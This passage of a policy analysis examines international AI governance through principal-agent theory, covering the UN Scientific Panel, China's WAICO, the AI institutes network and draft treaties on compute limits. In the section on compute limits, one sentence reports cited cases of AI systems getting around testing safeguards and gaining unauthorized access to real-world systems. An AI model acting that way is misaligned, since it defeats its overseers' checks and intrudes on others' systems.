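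In Bradley and Kelley's terms, the Panel has only limited authority to research and advise. It has no right to demand information from companies or governments. If only a developer knows what its newest model can do, the Panel has to wait for someone to publish the evidence.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance has virtually no delegated authority. Governments, companies and other groups meet for up to two days a year, and two co-chairs write a summary. The resolution that created it scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

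### How the mandate narrowed

The early proposals were for a more ambitious panel. In February 2025, a United Nations paper on the first consultations with member states listed scanning for future developments, early warnings and targeted research among the Panel's possible tasks. In the first full draft, which Costa Rica and Spain prepared in March, the Panel would still assess AI's "capabilities", identify biases in models and produce "timely and adaptive outputs" (quoted in International Chamber of Commerce [ICC], 2025).

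Most of this was gone by the second revision, on June 4. That draft limited the Panel to existing research and one annual report. It also introduced the word "non-prescriptive", according to *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* by CADE, a civil-society project that followed the talks.

The loss of early warnings matters most for frontier AI. WHO staff can raise an alarm during an outbreak, while the Panel might not report on a new AI capability until months after it appears. The Panel does have some room to respond faster, because it can write thematic briefs on subjects it thinks need them.

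The later drafts changed other parts of the contract:

| Version (2025) | Nominations by governments | Limit on Panel members | Military AI | Planned follow-up to the Dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second revision, June 4 | Considered | None | Mentions only that the Compact is non-military | A chapter in the review of the Compact |
| Third revision, June 24 | Considered | Two per nationality | Outside the resolution's focus | A separate resolution on AI governance |
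| Fourth revision, July 17 | Not mentioned | Two per affiliation | Outside the activities of the Panel and Dialogue | A negotiated declaration |
| Final text, August 26 | Considered | Two per nationality or affiliation | Outside the activities of the Panel and Dialogue | Consultations on "common understandings" |

In the United Nations' second revision, "non-military" described only the scope of the Compact. By the fourth, it limited what the Panel and the Dialogue could do. This fits Bradley and Kelley's expectation that states guard their control most closely where national security is involved. The exclusion is large, because a general-purpose model that helps a company find flaws in its own software could also help an army find flaws in an enemy's.

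The plans for a follow-up grew during drafting, and the third revision of the United Nations text would have led to a General Assembly resolution on AI governance. Under the final text, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue will only consult governments about priorities, to prepare for a review of the Compact.

Not every change weakened the Panel. The June 4 draft only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, but the final text requires them to. The Panel's co-chairs may also have to answer questions in the Assembly twice a year instead of once. This gives governments slightly more oversight, but no power to edit the report.

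The drafts show what changed but not which governments demanded the changes. The Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries that negotiated together with China, said it had shown "considerable flexibility", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. It wanted the new bodies to help developing countries build their own AI capacity. The European Union said it had prioritized the Panel's scientific independence.

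### Who chooses the Panel, and who pays

Negotiators considered several ways of choosing the Panel's members. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* describes the May draft, in which a separate committee of 20 would have appointed them. Governments would have chosen half of that committee and the UN Secretary-General the other half. In the final version, the Secretary-General recommends 40 people after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them.

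This gives the Secretary-General the same kind of drafting power as the agent has in the three-state example. António Guterres picked his 40 from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by three UN bodies, according to the Inquirer. In February 2026 the Assembly voted on all the names at once. Ukraine had "serious reservations" about the Russian expert, who it said had close links to Russian state institutions, but it could not vote against him alone, so it abstained on the whole list.

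Governments have little control over the members once they are appointed. The resolution contains no procedure for dismissing them before their terms end in February 2029, and no rule on reappointment. In this respect the members resemble trustees more than agents. Britain urged the members to agree on how to weigh evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures.

Money is a more likely source of pressure. The March draft asked the Secretary-General to set up a secretariat, according to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*. The final text asks only for "appropriate Secretariat support" within existing resources. It encourages governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which must be made public. An AI developer could therefore help pay for a panel that assesses the risks of its products.

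A donor has fewer ways to influence the work here than at the WHO, because the Panel's main job is to write one report and its members don't work for the secretariat. But secretariat staff gather and summarize much of the research, so a donor could still make some subjects easier to cover than others.

The Assembly may decide whether to continue the arrangement when it reviews the Compact, during the session that begins in September 2027. The final text allows a review of the Panel and the Dialogue, which the June 4 draft would have required, but it has no rule for what happens if the Assembly makes no decision. That omission probably favors the Panel, because its opponents would need to win a vote to close it.

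### How the United States and China voted

Neither the United States nor China requested a vote on the Panel's founding resolution in August 2025. Six months later, the United States requested a vote on the appointment of the Panel's members, and the Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. China, Russia, and American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favor, according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*.

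The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" and urged the UN not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The United States also refused to "cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to authoritarian influence, and complained that the selection of members had not been transparent.

The Panel cannot regulate, so the United States was not being asked to cede any authority to it. The US objection makes more sense as a worry about what the Panel might lead to. Barnett and Finnemore argue that expert bodies gain influence by defining problems, and a UN report on which AI risks are serious could become the basis for later rules. The United States would have one vote out of 193 on those rules, and Hawkins and colleagues expect powerful states to resist delegation under that kind of voting system.

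The complaint about transparency is harder to judge. The open call had published criteria, but these do not explain how the UN narrowed 2,600 names to 40. The list did include two experts from the United States, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*.

China gave up very little by voting yes. The Panel cannot examine its military AI, demand data from its companies or tell the government what to do. After the vote, China's representative urged the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", which matched the priorities of the developing countries it had negotiated with. The vote is therefore weak evidence that China would accept an AI authority with real powers.

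### The Panel's first report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence published its first report, the *Preliminary Report* (2026), in July 2026, about five months after its members took office. The report aims for a balanced analysis of risks and opportunities. It covers science, health, education, agriculture, the economy, security, human rights, culture and child safety, and ends with gaps in the evidence and the scope of the Panel's mandate. According to McNeil's *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* (2026), the Panel warned in the report about the concentration of AI.

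States asked for this breadth, but a panel of 40 part-time experts that must cover farming and culture has less time to study what the newest models can do, which is what a frontier AI regulator would care about most. Like the World Bank's instructions to promote growth and protect forests, the mandate probably won votes by including something for everyone.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

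China has meanwhile sponsored an organization outside the UN. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. The signatories included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa, Kenya and Serbia. Eight more countries, among them Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, signed on July 30 and 31, according to Qianlong, a Beijing news site. By November, China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members.

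China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization that promotes cooperation and global governance on AI, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China, reports in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* that a Council makes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. SESEC also reports that any state can join, and that the Council can admit observers and create working groups.

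SESEC's summary of the agreement leaves out most of what a principal-agent analysis would need. It gives no voting rule, no formula for members' contributions and no procedure for choosing the head of the Secretariat. According to the summary, WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance. Veronika Blablová also wrote in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (Central European Institute of Asian Studies, 2026) that little was known about how the organization would work or who would fund it.

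If the Council decides by consensus, any member can block a decision, including China and a small state like Lesotho. Under majority voting, China could in principle be outvoted.

WAICO's announced tasks need little authority over its members. It will train people, share technology, match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and support the UN's work. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, also lists harmonizing technical standards and supporting open-source AI. Standards would be the most important of these tasks if members adopted them widely. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* reports that Ma Zhaoxu, a senior Chinese diplomat, said in 2025 that the organization would start by drafting technical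 and ethical guidelines. No published description of WAICO's work includes inspecting AI developers or checking members' compliance.

China's legislature ratified the agreement on November 6, 2026, making China the first country to do so. Three days later, Xinhua reported that China's foreign ministry still spoke of getting the organization running. On November 18, Russia's government accepted the agreement and told its foreign ministry to notify China, according to the broadcaster Vesti. Neither government specified in its announcement how many ratifications the agreement needs to take effect.

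### What the host gains

China could have a lot of influence over WAICO even if it has only one vote. Its officials will be close to the Secretariat and may be able to shape proposals early, as American officials can at the IMF in Washington. A new secretariat that depends on its host for offices, visas and experienced staff may be even easier to influence.

China also supplies much of what the other members want. At the launch, President Xi Jinping promised AI training for developing countries, regional cooperation centers and an AI-powered weather warning system. If China pays for these under separate agreements, it will be a separate principal for that work, whatever the Council's voting rule. Governments that hope for cheap models and training also have a reason not to oppose China in the Council.

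Threatening to leave would give China more leverage at WAICO than it gave the United States at the WHO, because WAICO would lose its headquarters and main sponsor if China left. The other members have some leverage too, because China wants the organization to look global, and many departures would undermine that. Their bargaining power depends on how easily they can get AI elsewhere.

### China's case and its critics

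China presents WAICO as an answer to developing countries' demands for a say over AI. An article in Economic Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, argued in November 2026 that AI governance was fragmented and that developing countries were badly under-represented. Guterres gave WAICO some support at its launch, saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

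Critics see WAICO as a way to spread Chinese rules. Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, writing in the CEIAS collection, expects it to promote "cyber sovereignty", the idea that each state may control its own digital sphere without outside interference on human rights. He points out that an organization can shape international practice by training officials and convening governments, even if it never replaces an existing body. Blablová thinks WAICO mostly packages projects that China already runs with individual countries, and that it is a mistake to treat it mainly as a rule-setter. She suggests that Chinese norms may spread more through the technology than through documents.

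China's complaint about representation is fair for some AI bodies, including the network of institutes. It is less fair for the UN Panel, because developing countries helped write its terms and the resolution requires geographic balance. The critics may be right about China's aims, but WAICO has done too little for anyone to test their predictions. Its first budget and choice of head will be better evidence than its launch speeches.

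### The network of AI institutes

Some countries have cooperated on testing frontier AI without creating an agent. Britain and the United States announced national AI safety institutes in November 2023, and other governments followed. In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China was not a member, and of the ten founders only Kenya later joined WAICO.

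Institutes from the United States, Britain and Singapore led the network's first joint test before the launch. Several teams tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on academic knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages. They did this partly to improve the tests themselves, since small differences in prompts or settings can change a model's score. A later exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents for fraud, cybersecurity risks and leaks of sensitive information.

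Each institute works for its own government. The network has no independent secretariat that could order a test or publish a finding over a member's objection, and a member that dislikes a joint project can stay out of it. Agency slack is not a problem for the network as a whole, because nobody has delegated anything to it. The difficulty is getting members to do things that are burdensome or politically awkward.

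This arrangement has advantages for sensitive work. British and American testers jointly evaluated models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024 without having to share what they learned with every government in the network. But the companies gave them access voluntarily, and governments cannot use joint tests to learn about a model that its developer declines to submit.

Because there is no shared contract, each government can also change its institute's purpose without the other members' consent. In February 2025, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, to concentrate on threats such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That June, the United States turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center still evaluates security risks, but its tasks now include guarding against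 what the administration considers burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The new name describes a narrower shared purpose, agreeing on how to measure what AI systems can do. That may have helped to keep the United States involved, because governments can agree on how to run a test without agreeing on what to do if a model fails it.

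## How much discretion states would grant an AI authority

In the autumn of 2026, several governments and the UN Secretary-General asked for more international authority over AI than the UN Panel, WAICO or the network of institutes has. Their appeals are short and leave open how much an organization's staff could decide alone. Researchers have drafted more detailed designs, which better indicate what an AI authority's contract might contain.

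### What governments have asked for

Leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which the office of the President of the Republic of Finland published on September 21, 2026. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Türkiye, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, as well as Kenya and South Africa, which had also signed WAICO's founding agreement. No one from the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, India or Russia was on the published list. Most of the signatories could favor strict inspections while expecting few in their own countries.

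The Call asks companies for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by people with enough access to assess the risks. It asks governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. Only its last request concerns a new institution, which it asks UN members to "explore" creating.

Five days later Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that states should consider a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards (Garekar 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). A framework convention sets out principles and institutions, and usually leaves detailed obligations to later agreements. Governments find such a treaty easier to sign, but the institutions it creates have little to enforce until members agree on the details. Balakrishnan named the IAEA and the International Telecommunication Union,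 which sets technical standards for telecoms, as possible models. He thought it was too late to call for a halt because of superpower rivalry and the money at stake, but he wanted "mechanisms to intervene" when autonomous systems go wrong.

At a summit in Barbados in November, Guterres urged governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with credible and independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that accountability must also reach the companies that build these systems (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He leaves office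 at the end of December, so someone else will have to pursue the plan.

The United States had already taken a different course. In September, President Trump brought together AI executives, who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

None of these appeals is for a body that could order a developer to stop. They are probably closer to the most these governments would accept than to the least, because the UN Panel's mandate narrowed once governments began negotiating its text.

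### The proposals as contracts

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence Proposal for a Global Solution* (Erdélyi and Goldsmith, 2020) was an early proposal for an international agency, possibly called the International Artificial Intelligence Organization, that would serve as a forum and help write uniform standards. The paper also draws on the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who call international law "harder" when its rules are more precise, when they bind states more firmly, and when states give a third party authority to interpret and apply them. Because these features can vary separately, a treaty can be precise and binding while delegating very little authority.

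*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. To be certified, a country's regulation of civilian AI would have to meet international standards. Members could refuse to import goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and stop selling those countries specialized chips. According to *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* (Trager, Kreps and Harack), a country could be denied certification because its laws were weak or because it did not enforce them.

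Under this contract, the organization would decide whether to certify governments, and members would use their own trade rules to penalize those that failed. Members might have to adopt these trade restrictions to be certified themselves. A failed certification would then trigger the penalty by default, much as the old UN sanctions on Iran returned in 2025 without a new vote to impose them. Because the certification decision would be so important, members would have a strong reason to keep control of it.

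The threat would work best against countries that need their partners' markets more than those partners need theirs. A small exporter could hardly ignore it. But a ban on everything made with American AI would hurt the importing country badly, so members would probably never refuse to certify the United States. The proposal also doesn't cover AI that states build for military or intelligence use.

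In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed the broadest delegation. Their consortium would be the only institution allowed to train AI above a computing limit, which they suggested setting at 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that make up a training run. Members would check each other's compliance, restrict chip exports to countries that stayed out, and make cloud companies block larger runs outside the consortium. In return, members would share the scientific and economic benefits.

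MAGIC's staff would build the technology as well as judge its safety. They would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and move on to stronger ones only after proving the earlier designs safe. The paper sets out no governing board or voting rule, and leaves political feasibility aside. Those are serious gaps, because the plan would weaken several of the usual controls. Scientists would work in separate compartments under strict secrecy agreements, so governments would struggle to learn what they were doing. Governments would also have no rival developer to compare MAGIC with.

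A later version of the idea accepts a narrower membership. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* argues that such a project would be more feasible than one led by the UN and less vulnerable to deadlock in the Security Council. But it would also be less legitimate and less likely to include China.

### A draft treaty with two vetoes

The most detailed contract is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes stopping progress toward AI much smarter than humans, potentially for decades. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would decide by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work under a Director-General whom the Council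 could recall.

The treaty's main rules depend on the size of a training run:

- Parties would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP could start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site had both approved them in writing.
- Smaller runs would need no permission.

Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. A cluster of that size takes about a week to perform 10^22 operations, so it would take about two years to perform 10^24. The limit on chips therefore makes it hard to secretly break the limit on training.

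States would impose the main halt themselves, in the treaty text. The technical body would have discretion over narrower questions. It could approve training methods, make exceptions for work such as medical technology, and pause a training run that showed worrying capabilities. In an emergency, the Director-General could change the thresholds immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

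Each Council member could veto the technical body's decisions. The draft's wording seems to extend this veto to pauses, which would let the United States cancel a pause on an American company's training run. The United States could not as easily start a new run between the two thresholds, because the Chinese inspector would have to agree.

Surprise inspections of suspicious sites, which the draft calls challenge inspections, would also need the Council's consensus, so neither the United States nor China would have to accept one it opposed. Scher and colleagues modeled this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under the Convention a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council votes to stop it.

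The draft makes up for this by relying on the two countries' own intelligence services. The technical body would have to give both countries everything it learned. By contrast, after UNSCOM, the Security Council's Amorim panel wanted information to flow only from governments to inspectors.

The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose is very precise and very binding, in Abbott and Snidal's terms, but the United States and China could take back most of the authority it delegates. Scher and colleagues chose to leave these two countries in control even though they think the alternative to a treaty may be human extinction. They say that governments do not yet have the political will for the treaty.

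### An estimate for each task

States have not negotiated terms for an AI authority, so the estimates in the table are inferences from the theory and the earlier cases. The basic model predicts that states will grant more discretion where uncertainty is high and less where they disagree. They are also likely to grant less where a mistake would do serious harm, and more where they can easily check the staff's work.

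| Task | Uncertainty | Disagreement among states | Cost of a mistake | Checking the staff's work | Likely grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing evidence | High | Moderate | Low | Fairly easy | Free to reach conclusions, but with little power to demand data |
| Setting technical standards | High | Moderate on tests, high on limits | Moderate | Easy | Staff draft, states approve |
| Verifying compliance | High | High | High | Hard | Free to choose methods, but with precise limits on access |
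| Declaring that a model has crossed a capability threshold | Very high | High | High | Hard | May warn and convene states after consulting them |
| Ordering a halt | Very high | Very high | Very high | Hard | None, or a short pause that states can end |

The UN Panel already has some discretion to assess evidence. A mistaken report can embarrass a government, but it does not oblige anyone to act, and other scientists can criticize the reasoning. States would be slower to let an authority demand unpublished test results. Guterres wants more openness about serious incidents and near misses, but a company that reports a near miss may help its competitors or invite a lawsuit. States would agree more easily to confidential reporting than to publication.

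**Setting technical standards.** *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost all of the 20 jurisdictions address the same four functions in similar terms but differ in nearly everything else. Of the 17 that define which models their rules cover, only the European Union and South Korea set a numerical threshold on a property of the model itself. This suggests that states could agree more easily on what to test than on the threshold at which obligations begin.

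States have long accepted majority votes on technical matters. International technical unions began to use them in the 19th and early 20th centuries, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures*. But a safety standard for frontier AI could keep a rival's best product off the market, so governments would have more at stake than in most technical votes. The authority's staff would probably draft standards, member states would adopt them, and dissenters could opt out, as they can from changes to the International Health Regulations.

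**Verifying compliance.** Most nuclear inspections take place outside the nuclear powers, but an AI authority would have to inspect sites in the United States and China, because the most important frontier AI sites are there. Each would want to look closely at the other's data centers while revealing little about its own. Member states would also find it hard to judge the inspectors' work, because much of the evidence would be commercial or military secrets.

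States would probably write precise rules about which sites inspectors could enter and what they could copy, as states initially did for the IAEA. Within those limits, the authority's staff could choose how to count chips or which records to examine.

The Call asks for an institution that can convene states when a model crosses a threshold, but leaves open who would decide that it has. If the threshold is an amount of computing, anyone with the figures can tell whether a model has crossed it. If it is a capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, experts have to interpret test results, and the country whose company built the model has a reason to dispute them.

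A public declaration could also do harm, because it would show rivals and criminals what was now possible. The staff could not undo that, just as the WHO could not undo the effect of its travel advisories. States might require the head of an AI authority to consult the affected government and outside experts first, as the WHO's director-general must. The authority could also warn governments privately before making a public declaration.

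The consequences of a declaration would affect how much discretion states allowed. States could leave the judgment to the staff if a declaration led only to a meeting, but the countries with the leading developers would want a veto over any declaration that automatically stopped a training run.

**Ordering a halt.** States would probably keep this power, because they disagree about it most and each government can make the decision itself. Uncertainty is very high, but in the basic model uncertainty favors delegation only when the principal has no tolerable option of its own. States have also withheld similar powers from existing organizations. The IAEA's staff cannot shut down a nuclear plant, and the WHO cannot order a lockdown.

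States are more likely to accept a temporary pause. Suppose a government expects one in ten of the staff's warnings to be real, and expects to lose 100 units if it ignores a real one. If it ignores every warning, it will lose an average of 10 units per warning. The government should therefore accept a 30-day pause if it would lose only 2 units and developers would have enough time to fix the problem. It might lose 20 units from an open-ended pause, which a rival could refuse to lift, so it should reject one.

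But if the government thinks only one warning in a hundred will be real, the average loss from ignoring a warning is 1 unit, and it should reject even the short pause. States that all want to avoid the same disaster could therefore still disagree about a halt. The example also assumes that the staff do not issue warnings to suit one side.

A serious accident could change these beliefs, but the earlier cases give mixed evidence about whether states would then grant more power. States gave the IAEA wider powers after Iraq, but they gave the WHO no comparable powers after COVID-19. One difference is that the new nuclear inspections fell mainly on countries without nuclear weapons, while stronger WHO powers would have applied to every government. Limits on frontier AI would fall first on the United States and China. An accident would probably do more to persuade them to accept limits if both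 believed their own companies could have caused it.

### Speed, secrecy and compute limits

AI changes faster than most subjects of international agreements, which seems to favor giving an AI authority discretion. Its members could grant less of it by setting a precise limit on computing power, as in the MAGIC proposal and the 2025 draft treaty. Such a limit leaves inspectors little to interpret, but it soon goes out of date.

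According to Scher and colleagues, the computation needed to train AI to a given level has fallen by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, if a dangerous capability takes 10^25 FLOP when the treaty begins, developers could reach it with less than 10^24 FLOP, the draft's upper limit, after just over two years. A little over four years later, they could reach it with less than 10^22 FLOP, which requires no permission. The draft therefore also bans research that would make training more efficient, although Scher and colleagues admit that such a ban would be hard to verify.

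States could handle a steady trend without giving staff discretion, by agreeing in advance that the limit falls by two-thirds every year, from 10^24 FLOP to about 1.1 × 10^23 after two years. Staff would need discretion to respond to surprises like the transformer, the design behind modern language models. It cut the necessary computation about sevenfold, or roughly two years of progress at once. A temporary emergency power like the Director-General's 30 days suits such surprises well, because it lets experts act first and then returns the decision to states.

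A limit on training also does not cover models that companies have already built. The Call cites recent cases in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorized access to real-world systems. Scher and colleagues accept that once a model is dangerous to run, governments have to control its use as well as its training. That would require much more intrusive monitoring and more judgment from the staff, so states would be less willing to allow it.

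Companies hold most of the information that an authority would need. When the IAEA inspects a country, that country's government usually knows at least as much about the nuclear program as the inspectors do. But a government may know much less about an AI company's newest model than the company does. Under Trager and colleagues' approach, the international body would depend on national regulators to get this information. Under the 2025 draft, companies planning a training run above 10^22 FLOP would have to disclose all their training code and data to the technical body, which would share information about the run with both the United States and China. Companies in each country would presumably fight a rule that might reveal their methods to the other country's officials.

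An authority that depended on voluntary disclosure would have to keep the leading developers willing to cooperate, which would give those companies influence without a vote, as private lenders have at the IMF. The mandatory testing that the Call demands would reduce this dependence, but only if the governments that host those companies enforced it.

Military value discourages states from delegating even more than commercial value does. Governments could exclude military systems, as Trager and colleagues suggest, to make an agreement easier to sign. But Guterres told the Security Council that the line between civilian and military technology is blurring. An exclusion would also let a government avoid a limit by having its defense ministry conduct the training run.

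### Would an IAEA for AI work?

The head of the IAEA, which supporters of an AI inspectorate often cite, is skeptical of global controls on AI. In July 2026, Rafael Grossi told the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti that he was not a great supporter of what some people call AI governance. He thought algorithms were so complex that keeping track of developments in Russia, China and the United States was almost impossible, let alone pretending to govern them all together. He preferred to set some common criteria and work with the leading companies to get certain minimum guarantees, as the IAEA works with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company.

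The best reply to Grossi is that an authority would not need to follow every algorithm. The IAEA concentrates on the materials needed for a bomb, not on all of nuclear physics, and an AI authority could similarly concentrate on large clusters of chips and the few companies able to use them. Under Grossi's alternative, someone would still need to check whether companies were keeping their guarantees. Governments that wanted to rely on those guarantees across borders would have to trust each other's inspectors or create a common body.

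His objection is stronger against an authority that tries to judge what models can do. An inspector can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment, but counting chips shows only how much training is possible. Two models trained with the same amount of computing can differ greatly. This is another reason to expect states to delegate chip counting before they delegate judgments about what models can do.

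Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told the news site Lenta.ru in October 2026 that even verifying a comprehensive ban would be practically impossible. His reasons were that advanced work may be secret, the technology spreads quickly to many users, and developers can build it into a great many systems with both civilian and military uses. He also considered the Pentagon's position an important obstacle.

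Most of this applies to finished models, which people can copy and run in many places. Training a frontier model is harder to hide because it takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips, and a few companies make most of them. An authority could therefore verify a limit on large training runs even if it couldn't verify a ban on AI, which few governments want anyway. But this argument weakens as training becomes more efficient, and Scher and colleagues concede that inspectors might miss a small research group working with ordinary computers.

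States might also need something in return for accepting inspections, like the technical help that the IAEA was meant to provide. At the Barbados summit, participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips to give countries a basic level of computing power. Access to such a pool could give developing countries a reason to accept an authority's rules, but it would matter little to the United States or China, which already have the chips.

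Better inspection methods cannot answer Kozyulin's point about the Pentagon, because the United States would still have to decide that limiting China's military AI was worth limiting its own. It made a similar choice in the 1991 START treaty, when it and the Soviet Union each agreed to give up thousands of nuclear warheads. But START left verification to the two governments, which inspected each other without an international secretariat.

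## How rival states could keep control of an AI authority

The United States and China would each want enough control over an AI authority to stop the other from using it against them. The states that have asked for an authority would also want a say, although few of them have frontier developers. If the contract did not satisfy the two rivals, the authority would have nothing important to inspect.

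### Where the three sides stood in late 2026

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI directly, without any international staff. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep AI models away from non-state actors, and China's foreign ministry confirmed that the governments would hold a dialogue, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). Officials held a first round in September, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026).

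At a summit in Washington that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and open a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments as saying the dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Neither the dialogue nor the channel delegates any authority, and either government can end them by no longer taking part.

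Earlier talks, in 2024, went badly. The United States brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Carnegie thinks the United States should still refuse to trade chips for safety commitments. That would rule out the most obvious side payment Washington could offer China for accepting inspections.

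In November, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States would not allow anything that would "control and stifle" AI. News reports differ on what else he opposed. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reports that he rejected "any form of robust regulation", while Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) reports that he rejected "globalist regulation". The second version would leave room for strict American rules, but both are unfavorable to an international authority.

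Trump was less hostile to agreements with China alone. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how this would work.

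China supports international rules more openly. ThePrint reported that Xi said WAICO, the organization China hosts in Shanghai, could set governance rules and make AI a "public good". In Shenzhen he called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that in China, human control effectively means control by Communist Party bodies. Supporting an organization in Shanghai also falls far short of offering to admit foreign inspectors to Chinese labs.

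The third group includes Singapore and the other signatories of the September call for control of frontier AI. Garekar reports that Singapore's foreign minister wanted all states to have a meaningful stake in any lasting arrangement, not only those with the most advanced models. These states do not form a bloc. Some have also joined WAICO, and American allies may well side with Washington when a vote concerns an American company.

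### Inspections and halts

Suppose for now that the third group acts together, and that the United States, China and this group have one vote each. As in the earlier example of three states and one agent, an approval rule requires all three to agree before the authority acts, while an override rule requires all three to agree to stop it.

Suppose the authority wants to inspect a data center in China. The United States would gain 5 units from the inspection and the third group would gain 3, but China would lose 4 because the inspectors may see commercial or military secrets. Under the approval rule, China blocks the inspection. Under the override rule, it goes ahead because only China wants to stop it. If the data center is in the United States instead, the two rivals' positions are reversed.

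Each rival would like to have a veto over inspections at home and to deny the other rival the same veto, but it cannot have both. With one inspection in each country under the override rule, each government gains 5 units from the inspection abroad and loses 4 from the one at home, for a net gain of 1. If they block each other's inspections, each gets 0. Two governments that distrust each other could therefore both agree to give up their vetoes.

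Rivals may, however, accept a halt to a training run only if it has a time limit. Suppose the host country loses 20 units from an open-ended halt and its rival gains 5. Under the override rule, one halt in each country would leave each with a net loss of 15, so both would refuse. With a 30-day halt, the host might lose only 2 and the rival gain 3, so one halt in each country would leave each with a net gain of 1. Both could accept that, as long as the halt lapsed unless all three voted to extend it.

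| Decision | Rule | Who can stop the agent | If the states deadlock | Each rival's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Approval | Any one of the three | No inspection | 0 |
| Inspection | Override | Only all three together | The inspection goes ahead | +1 |
| Open-ended halt | Approval | Any one of the three | Training continues | 0 |
| Open-ended halt | Override | Only all three together | Training stays stopped | −15 |
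| 30-day halt | Override, then approval to extend | All three together at first, any one after 30 days | Training resumes after 30 days | +1 |

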